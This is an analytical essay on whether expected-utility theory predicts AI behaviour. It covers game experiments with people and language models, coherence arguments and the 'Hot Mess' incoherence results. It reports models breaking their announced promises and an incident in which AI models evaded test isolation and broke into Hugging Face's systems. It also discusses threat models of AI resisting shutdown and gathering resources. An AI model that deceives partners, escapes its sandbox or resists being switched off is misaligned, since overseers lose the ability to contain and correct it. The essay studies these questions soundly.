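The gap between 31.3% and 6.5% remains hard to explain. Ma's students made one paid decision, and refusing cost them only about 30 US cents. Buskens's participants played each game 24 times, so they had time to calm down or to notice that refusing achieved nothing. An experimenter could test these explanations by varying the stakes and the number of rounds separately.

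Buskens's ultimatum game had no observability, yet responders refused a third of the unfair offers. If they understood the rules, they weren't choosing policies to maximize their money. Most weren't following a fixed rule to refuse unfair offers either, because they stopped refusing when it no longer cost the proposer anything. A taste for equality or for punishing unfairness best fits their behavior.

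Such a taste should also affect what people do in other games. In *Rejection of unfair offers in the ultimatum game*, Yamagishi's group later tested whether people who refuse unfair offers are also more cooperative, and found that they aren't. The group suggested that people refuse in order to avoid accepting an inferior status. That would explain refusals in private better than a taste for equality does, but it doesn't easily explain why refusals nearly disappeared in Buskens's impunity game.

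### Promises between language models

An experimenter can change one sentence in a language model's instructions and run the same model again. Several recent experiments test whether models keep commitments.

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), nine models learned what they had publicly promised to do in a game and then privately chose an act. They broke the promise in 56.6% of cases. But the researchers had assigned the promises, each game took place once, and nobody could see a model's disposition. Under these conditions, a model maximizing its own payoff would break any promise that lowered its payoff, whether it chose acts or policies, so the experiment can't distinguish choosing acts from choosing policies.

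In a second experiment, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026, *When Agents Lie*) let three models make their own announcements over ten rounds in groups of five. How often a model broke its announcements depended heavily on the game, and rates ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.6 in one game to 98.6% for Llama-4-Maverick in another. In a game where diners split the bill equally, Claude Opus 4.6 broke all its announcements in the first round but only 6% in the second. Its training hadn't changed between rounds, so the model itself must have adapted to what it saw. GPT-5.2 continued to break at least 90% of its announcements in the same game.

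These figures don't always measure selfishness. Llama often announced it would order an expensive meal and then ordered a cheap one, which left its whole group better off than if everyone had ordered expensive meals.

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) came closer to varying observability in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* They told nine models how similar each was to the other player in a prisoner's dilemma, on a scale from 0% to 100%. If a model treats this number as the chance that the other player will switch if the model does, cooperating can earn it more than defecting. With the dollar amounts used earlier, two defectors earn $1 each. Switching to cooperation earns $3 if the other player switches too and nothing otherwise, so it earns more on average when the chance is above one-third.

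Six of the nine models always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini always defected. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity but stopped cooperating at higher scores. GPT-4o mixed its choices throughout.

The six models adapted immediately, as we would expect if they were choosing policies. But the other player doesn't observe the model's policy, and the model only learns that the two tend to choose alike. Some models may also have reacted just to the mention of similarity. Three of them cooperated even when they knew only that a score existed, and Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 also responded to scores that were just random noise.

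At the other extreme, *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) had models submit programs that can read each other's code before they play, so each program's policy is completely visible. The models wrote programs that analyze their opponents and adapt to them. To see whether commitment depends on visibility, we would also need games in which the opponent can read the code only some of the time.

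A search of the literature from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that varied the chance of others seeing a language model's policy.

### The missing experiment

Tak and colleagues found that most models, like people, refused more unfair offers in the ultimatum game after prompts that induced sadness or disgust. They suggest that the models may have learned this pattern from descriptions of the game in their training text. The ten-dollar game would still be a good place to start, but an experimenter could describe it as two companies dividing the profit from a delivery contract.

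The proposer could be a simple program that sometimes gets a forecast of whether the model would refuse $2, based on many earlier replies by the same model. The experimenter announces the probability that the program gets a forecast. The program offers $5 if the model is forecast to refuse $2, and offers $2 if it is forecast to accept or if there is no forecast. The model should know that its present reply won't affect later forecasts, so that it can't refuse $2 to get better offers later. Afterwards, the experimenter would check that the forecasts were accurate.

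The experimenter could separate policy choice from selection by training copies of a model to earn money at one level of observability and testing them at another without further training. The table shows what a copy should do with a $2 offer.

| What explains the copy's behavior | Trained at 0.6, tested at 0.2 | Trained at 0.2, tested at 0.6 | Trained at 0.6, tested at 0.2 with a large bonus for accepting |
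|---|---|---|---|
| It chooses acts to earn money | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| It chooses policies to earn money | Accepts | Refuses | Accepts |
| Training selected a fixed rule | Refuses | Accepts | Refuses |
| Training selected a taste for fairness | Refuses | Accepts | Accepts |
| Some utility function fits | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction |

Some runs should include a percentage unrelated to the proposer, because models can react to meaningless numbers. In other runs, half of the proposers without a forecast should offer $5 anyway, to detect models that follow a fixed threshold.

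## What can the theory forecast about AI systems?

In the experiment with the delivery contract, every hypothesis except bare fitting makes a definite prediction, because the experimenter fixes the payoffs, the options and the observability. People who worry about advanced AI often want a broader prediction from expected-utility theory, about how a machine far more capable than today's would behave. In late 2021 the AI researcher Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that such machines could be catastrophic, published a written debate that touched on whether the theory can predict this.

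### A demand for advance predictions

Ngo asked what the theory had predicted before anyone observed it. Successful advance predictions would help distinguish a well-defined idea from an evocative metaphor. Ngo's example of such a metaphor was the investor George Soros's theory of reflexivity. If Soros said that reflexivity predicted some event, an outsider couldn't check, because the idea isn't precise enough to predict anything reliably.

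Yudkowsky replied by asking for a novel prediction from the notion of probability. Ngo suggested most applications of the central limit theorem, which explains why sums of many independent random quantities tend to follow a bell curve. Yudkowsky said that, in that case, every optimization algorithm that uses expected utility should count as a successful prediction from expected-utility theory. Ngo thought this was better than nothing but said such algorithms relied on fairly shallow properties of the theory.

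Yudkowsky thought the demand confused two kinds of theory. Newton's theory of gravity describes the world, and astronomers used it to predict where they would find Neptune. Probability theory and calculus are tools for reasoning, and we don't judge calculus by whether it can discover a planet by itself. He thought we should ask how we know that an AI will come close to maximizing expected utility, just as we can ask how we know that the planets move as the equations describe. Ngo accepted the point about calculus, but only because it is clear how to apply calculus to planets. He argued that it is less clear how to apply evolution to human culture, for example, and that people easily get confused when they try.

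Yudkowsky is right that no observation could refute the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem. But the prediction that a particular AI will behave like a maximizer is a claim about the world, so it needs evidence from observation, as Newton's theory did.

One reader of the debate proposed reinforcement learning as evidence. Many of its algorithms are based on the Bellman equation, which requires the value of a situation to equal the immediate reward plus the expected value of the best next step. A program can learn to play Atari games well by starting with random values and adjusting them until they satisfy the equation. This shows that engineers can build something close to a maximizer when they choose the reward themselves, but not that a system trained in some other way will become one.

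### Wentworth's bacteria

John Wentworth, another AI researcher, offered Ngo a prediction about bacteria. A bacterium can often turn substance A into B and B back into A, because it sometimes has too much of one and sometimes too much of the other. Wentworth predicted that we can assign a value to every substance in the cell, including those that carry energy, such that the cell suppresses any reaction whose ingredients are worth more than its products.

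Suppose converting A to B uses one unit of ATP, a molecule that carries energy, and so does converting B back to A. If the cell runs the first reaction, A plus one ATP must be worth no more than B. If it also runs the second, B plus one ATP must be worth no more than A. Adding the two inequalities gives 2 × (the value of ATP) ≤ 0, which is impossible if ATP is worth anything. So the cell should not run both reactions at once, which would drain its ATP the way a money pump drains an agent's money.

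Wentworth also sketched a prediction about uncertainty: if an organism stores resources for later, the value it places on each reserve should be a weighted average of that reserve's values in the environments that might come next, with the same weights for every reserve. For example, suppose one reserve is worth 1 in good times and 5 in a famine, and the organism treats it as worth 2. The weight on famine is then 0.25, since 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 5 = 2. The organism should therefore treat a second reserve, worth 2 in good times and 4 in a famine, as worth 2.5. If it treats the second reserve as worth 3.5, the prediction fails.

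Wentworth hadn't seen any data on either prediction and expected some exceptions, such as cells burning energy to keep a concentration steady or to react quickly to a change. If biologists found a cycle that seemed wasteful, Wentworth would expect them to discover that it did something useful. Another participant objected that no finding could then count against the theory. Wentworth answered that expecting to find a use was also a prediction. If biologists investigated the anomaly and found nothing new, that would be "a very big strike against expected utility theory."

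Other sciences treat anomalies the same way. Someone in the discussion pointed out that if an engine seemed to beat the limits set by thermodynamics, physicists would look for a hidden source of energy before giving up thermodynamics. But how much a failed search counts against the theory depends on how easily people can find a hidden use where none exists. Suppose biologists would find one 90% of the time if the theory were right about bacteria and 30% of the time if it were wrong. A failed search would then cut the odds in favor of the theory to a seventh of their previous value (0.1/0.7). If inventive biologists could find a supposed use 80% of the time even when the theory was wrong, a failed search would only halve the odds (0.1/0.2), and a successful one would provide almost no evidence for the theory.

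So Wentworth's rule answers the charge of unfalsifiability only if someone decides in advance what counts as a use and when to stop looking for one. Biologists could agree to disable one of the two reactions and measure how fast the bacteria grow in a list of environments. If the altered bacteria grew at least as fast in all of them, the cycle would count as having no use. Even then, the result would be evidence against the claim that natural selection made this metabolism efficient, not against the theorem.

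Wentworth's rule also applies to a responder that refuses $2. If the options are acts and utility is money, the refusal is an anomaly. On the relocation reading, the hidden cause is that proposers can often tell what the responder will do. If proposers turn out to recognize refusers only 10% of the time and otherwise offer $2, that cause is missing, and a defender who follows the rule has to count this against the relocation reading.

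### Does consistency lead to goals?

Yudkowsky and others have argued that advanced AI systems will avoid wasting what they value, so they will maximize expected utility, and that such systems are likely to be dangerous. The last step does not follow, because Shah's twitching robot also maximizes expected utility. Shah has since added that an AI that could foresee everything would have no use for probabilities, and the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms would then require little more than transitivity. It would be very odd if a consistent ranking were enough to make a machine dangerous. Shah still thinks people are likely to build AI systems that pursue goals, but for reasons other than the theorem.

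Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies that the arguments can change what is probable without making anything impossible. Grace imagines a shopping assistant that offers $5 a week for a gym membership, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then takes a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for what it could have had for $5. Suppose the assistant has separate tendencies to get a better membership and to save money, whose strengths vary from one comparison to the next. Then, even though an observer can always say that it wanted exactly this series of deals, the assistant has a reason to change, and its builders have a reason to change it. It might also lose out to assistants that waste less.

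Grace expects such changes to make an agent a more consistent version of what it already was. If it trades anywhere from 10 to 15 blue balls for a red one, it will probably settle on a rate of about 12. It is unlikely to become strongly attached to one particular sequence of trades. It will also pursue its aims more effectively because it no longer works against itself.

This pressure may be weak. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) lists four conditions for an agent to reform itself: it must be able to detect the inconsistency, stand to lose enough to care, want to fix it, and be able to change its own preferences. Humans have had hundreds of thousands of years to become consistent and, as Grace notes, still give inconsistent answers to Allais's questions. The claim is testable if someone specifies what waste should shrink and over what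 period. For example, one could measure how much money successive versions of a shopping assistant lose on pointless series of trades. If the losses didn't shrink even though the developers could see them, the pressure would be too weak to matter for that product.

### Training on outcomes

Yudkowsky returned to the question in the second half of 2026, arguing in a comment under Shah's essay that Shah's objection ignores how AI systems come about. Reinforcement learning usually grades what a system achieves, so a system that ran in circles would get poor grades, and training would remove any preference for doing so. Yudkowsky cited "Huggingface" as an example of the result. This refers to an incident in July 2026 in which, according to OpenAI's technical report, its models got past the controls that isolated them during a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company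 that hosts AI models. OpenAI calls this an unintended by-product of the models' attempts to solve the test. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16 (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*), and OpenAI announced five days later that its own models were responsible.

Another commenter answered that Yudkowsky's argument has two parts. The first is that the system cares about outcomes, and the second is that a capable system that cares about outcomes will behave dangerously. Shah argued only that the first part needs its own support. The fact that companies train AI on outcomes is good support, but it doesn't follow from the theorem.

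I think this answer is right, and the first part is also less secure than Yudkowsky's comment suggests. Training on outcomes removes a preference about acts only if the preference lowers the grade. A purchasing program graded on savings would lose a preference for trading in circles, but it could keep a habit of calling the oldest supplier first if the order didn't affect savings. Some preferences about acts even raise the grade. If proposers can see a responder's policy and the grade is money, training favors a responder that refuses $2. Training may produce that responder by instilling a dislike of low offers in themselves, so a system selected for an outcome need not care about that outcome.

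The Hugging Face incident doesn't show whether those models wanted a high score or had learned in training to try everything that might produce an answer. One could distinguish these explanations by running the models in a sealed copy of the test and telling them that answers from outside would score zero. A model that wanted a high score would then have no reason to look outside.

### Must a capable agent avoid exploitation?

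The argument that advanced AI will maximize expected utility starts from the claim that any other agent will accept trades that leave it worse off by its own standards. The philosopher Elliott Thornley pointed out in 2023 that none of the theorems people cite for this claim states it. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, for example, includes nothing about losses. The closest is the result about dominated policies, which applied to the ten-dollar game, but it assumes that the agent can already rank every payoff, as it can when payoffs are sums of money.

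Thornley's main target is the completeness axiom. Suppose an agent has no preference between a fast supplier and a cheap one, and a $1 discount on either wouldn't create one. The agent isn't indifferent, because an indifferent agent would take whichever supplier offered the discount. If the agent swaps the cheap supplier for the fast one, and then pays $1 to swap back, it has lost a dollar. It can avoid this by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. This rule forbids the second swap and never makes the agent act against its preferences, provided that those are transitive and it knows which trades are coming. So an agent can violate completeness and still be safe from this kind of exploitation.

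In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) rejects the argument for different reasons. Nobody has shown that violating continuity leads to a guaranteed loss. At worst, the agent would pay a fixed price, such as a penny, to avoid any chance of some disaster, whether one in ten or one in a billion. Bales suspects, though, that the exploitation argument for completeness works if the aim is only to model behavior.

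Bales also doubts that capable systems will avoid exploitation altogether. Company boards compete fiercely and still decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences even when every member's own preferences are consistent. An inconsistency does no harm unless somebody notices it and can exploit it. Swindlers usually rely on false information or better knowledge, and consistent preferences don't protect against either. Checking every preference against every other also takes computing power that a company could use to make its system better at something else. Bales concludes that AI systems will probably come closer to maximizing expected utility where they are most likely to meet exploiters, but may not elsewhere.

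Even a perfect maximizer would be unpredictable unless we knew something about its utility function and its beliefs, as Bales also points out.

### Which forecasts need utility over outcomes?

The most worrying forecast is that advanced AI will try to gain resources and avoid being switched off, whatever its final goal. A small calculation shows how much this depends on what the utilities are assigned to. Suppose a robot can either let someone switch it off, which leads to one final state, or stay on and choose among three others. If we draw utilities for the four final states at random, the robot must stay on to reach the best one in 75% of draws.

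Now suppose utility depends on the history, which includes which of three buttons the robot tries to press next. If the robot is on, the buttons lead to the three different states. If it is off, they do nothing, but each attempt still makes a different history. There are now three possible histories with the robot on and three with it off, so it prefers to stay on in only half of the random draws of utilities. Random utilities over histories therefore give no reason to expect that the robot will resist being switched off.

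*Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will* describes a hypothetical trading program that maximizes only profit. A second program could assign utility 1 to copying the first one's trade when the trade is legal, and to making no trade when it isn't. The second program maximizes its utility perfectly and never breaks the law. Developers might have to train two systems to build it, which would roughly double the cost, and with very advanced systems they might be unable to tell whether an act was acceptable. Expected-utility theory doesn't predict how large these practical obstacles are.

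The forecast about resources also requires more than an agent that cares about outcomes. The agent must have what Bales calls a "broadly-scoped" utility function, such as one that assigns one unit to every game of chess won, anywhere and at any time. An agent with that function could always use more computers, whereas one that wants only to win the present game by legal moves would soon run out of uses for them.

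| Forecast | What it assumes besides maximization |
|---|---|
| The system won't pay to trade in circles | Utility depends on what it ends up with, including money |
| It resists being switched off | Utility depends on later outcomes that it can improve only while it is running |
| It keeps gathering resources | More resources always allow better outcomes, and it has no cheaper way to get them |
| It breaks rules when that pays | It attaches no utility to following the rules, and expects no serious penalty |
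| It refuses $2 in the ten-dollar game | Utility is money, the options are policies, and observability is above 0.4 |

### Are more capable models more coherent?

If Grace is right about the pressure toward consistency, more capable AI models should tend to be more coherent. Mazeika and colleagues found this trend in models' stated preferences, and *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) reports it in their choices between realistic tasks. Ajayi and colleagues, who found many inconsistencies using ladders of statements, concluded that reasoning before answering matters more for coherence than model size does.

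Consistent choices don't always carry over to other behavior. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utility functions to seven models' choices about religion, animals, countries and policy. The functions correctly predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. The small Qwen3.5-9B, at 93.6%, was about as predictable as the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2, at 93.4%. But the paper found a gap between these utilities and what the models did when the outcomes served as incentives.

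Developers also train models directly for consistency, which makes the trend harder to interpret. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) describes training that teaches models to respond the same way to prompts that differ only in an irrelevant detail. If larger models get more of this training, they could become more coherent without any pressure from exploitation. The same paper reports that models' personas still drift over long conversations and tasks.

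Long tasks are also where the forecast has done worst. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong thing or by behaving erratically. They gave models the same task at least 30 times and divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers scatter around their average. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that answers 12 half the time and 14 otherwise averages 13, so its squared bias is 9, its variance is 1 and its error-incoherence is 10%. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 otherwise has no bias and a variance of 16, so its error-incoherence is 100%.

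Hägele and colleagues applied versions of this measure to science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and safety questions. The models included Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, all from 2025. The longer a model reasoned or the more steps it took, the more of its error came from variance. When the researchers split the answers to each question into a shorter and a longer half, the longer half had clearly higher error-incoherence but similar accuracy, so the trend wasn't only due to harder questions taking longer.

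In the Qwen3 family, larger models made less erratic errors on easy questions, but on the hardest questions error-incoherence stayed the same or rose, though these results were noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, so they seemed to learn where to go sooner than they learned to move there reliably.

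These results are easy to misread because error-incoherence is the share of total error that comes from variance. Suppose a larger model cuts squared bias from 4 to 1 and variance from 4 to 2. Its answers scatter less and its total error falls from 8 to 3, but its error-incoherence rises from 50% to 67%. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* criticizes the Anthropic paper for switching between this technical sense of "incoherence" and the ordinary one. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments leave its conclusion open. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers, replied that smarter models do make less incoherent errors on a fixed task, but that the effect of task length is extremely robust. People will give smarter models longer tasks, so Sohl-Dickstein expects their errors to become more incoherent overall.

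That is a reasonable forecast about errors, but error-incoherence doesn't measure whether a model has a consistent utility function. If the right answer were 10, a model with a consistent preference for missing it by exactly 4 could pick 6 or 14 at random, and its error-incoherence would also be 100%. Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with clear targets and think the models' training rewarded roughly the right thing. They warn that where training rewards the wrong thing, bias could come to dominate as models improve.

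Anyone who forecasts that "capable systems will be coherent" has to say whether that means transitive choices, stable behavior over a long task, or errors that come only in small part from variance, because the same model can improve on one of these measures and get worse on another.

### A purchasing agent that walks away

*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* suggests that AI systems that work with one another will have to be predictable enough for others to plan around them. If so, commitment dispositions should become more useful, because other systems will know about them. Suppose a company's AI agent buys a part that is worth $100 to the company and costs suppliers $90 to make. A supplier can ask for $98, which leaves the company $2 of the $10 gain, or for $95, which leaves it $5. The agent walks away from $98, and a manager claims that it is maximizing over policies. To turn this into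 a forecast, the manager writes down the following before running any more tests:

- **Payoff:** the company's saving, which is $100 minus the price, or nothing if there is no deal.
- **Chooser:** the agent as the company uses it, with its training finished.
- **Policies:** for each price, buy or walk away. The agent can't bluff or haggle, and it never meets the same supplier twice.
- **Observability:** the probability *p* that a supplier has an accurate forecast of the agent's policy. Suppliers with a forecast ask for the highest price the agent will pay, and the others ask for $98. The agent knows all this.
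- **Rival hypothesis:** the agent follows a fixed rule of walking away whenever the company would get less than 30% of the gain.

The manager has seen the agent decline to buy at $98 when *p* was 0.6. Both hypotheses fit this observation, so the manager can't use it to choose between them. It does count against the idea that the agent chooses acts to save money, because buying would have saved $2.

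To predict new cases, let *L* be the saving at the higher price and *H* the saving at the lower one. Let *c* be any extra cost of walking away, and *h* the share of suppliers without a forecast who ask for the lower price anyway. Walking away from the higher price is the better policy when

*p* × (*H* − *L*) > (1 − *p*) × (1 − *h*) × (*L* + *c*).

The left side is what the company gains from better offers, and the right side is what it loses when the agent turns down a supplier who had no forecast. In the case the manager has already seen, this is $1.80 against $0.80. The manager then picks five new situations:

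| New situation | Average saving if it refuses the higher price | Average saving if it accepts both | Policy-level prediction at the higher price | Fixed-rule prediction at the higher price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *p* is 0.2 | $1.00 | $2.00 | Buys | Walks away |
| *p* is 0.6, but having no part costs the company $4 | $1.40 | $2.00 | Buys | Walks away |
| *p* is 0.6, and the prices are $96 and $92 | $4.80 | $4.00 | Walks away | Buys |
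| *p* is 0.3 | $1.50 | $2.00 | Buys | Walks away |
| *p* is 0.3, and three-quarters of suppliers without a forecast ask for $95 | $4.13 | $3.58 | Walks away | Walks away |

The third situation is included to detect an agent that buys more readily whenever something changes. The last two situations have the same observability but opposite policy-level predictions, so an agent that reacts only to *p* will get one of them wrong. An agent that dislikes lopsided deals should also fail, since it would turn down $98 in the first situation and probably buy at $96 in the third.

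The manager tells the agent to save the company money but doesn't tell it to compare policies. The manager runs each situation 100 times with different wording, and in separate runs asks the agent for the odds and for the average saving under each policy. If the agent gets these wrong, its choices don't test the claim, and the manager has to explain the situation better and start again.

Suppose the agent gets them right but still walks away from $98 in most runs when *p* is 0.2. Wentworth's rule allows the manager to propose one hidden cause. Perhaps the agent expects suppliers to tell one another how it behaved. If so, it should start buying once it learns that suppliers can't communicate. If it learns this and still walks away in most runs, the manager should give up the policy-level claim.
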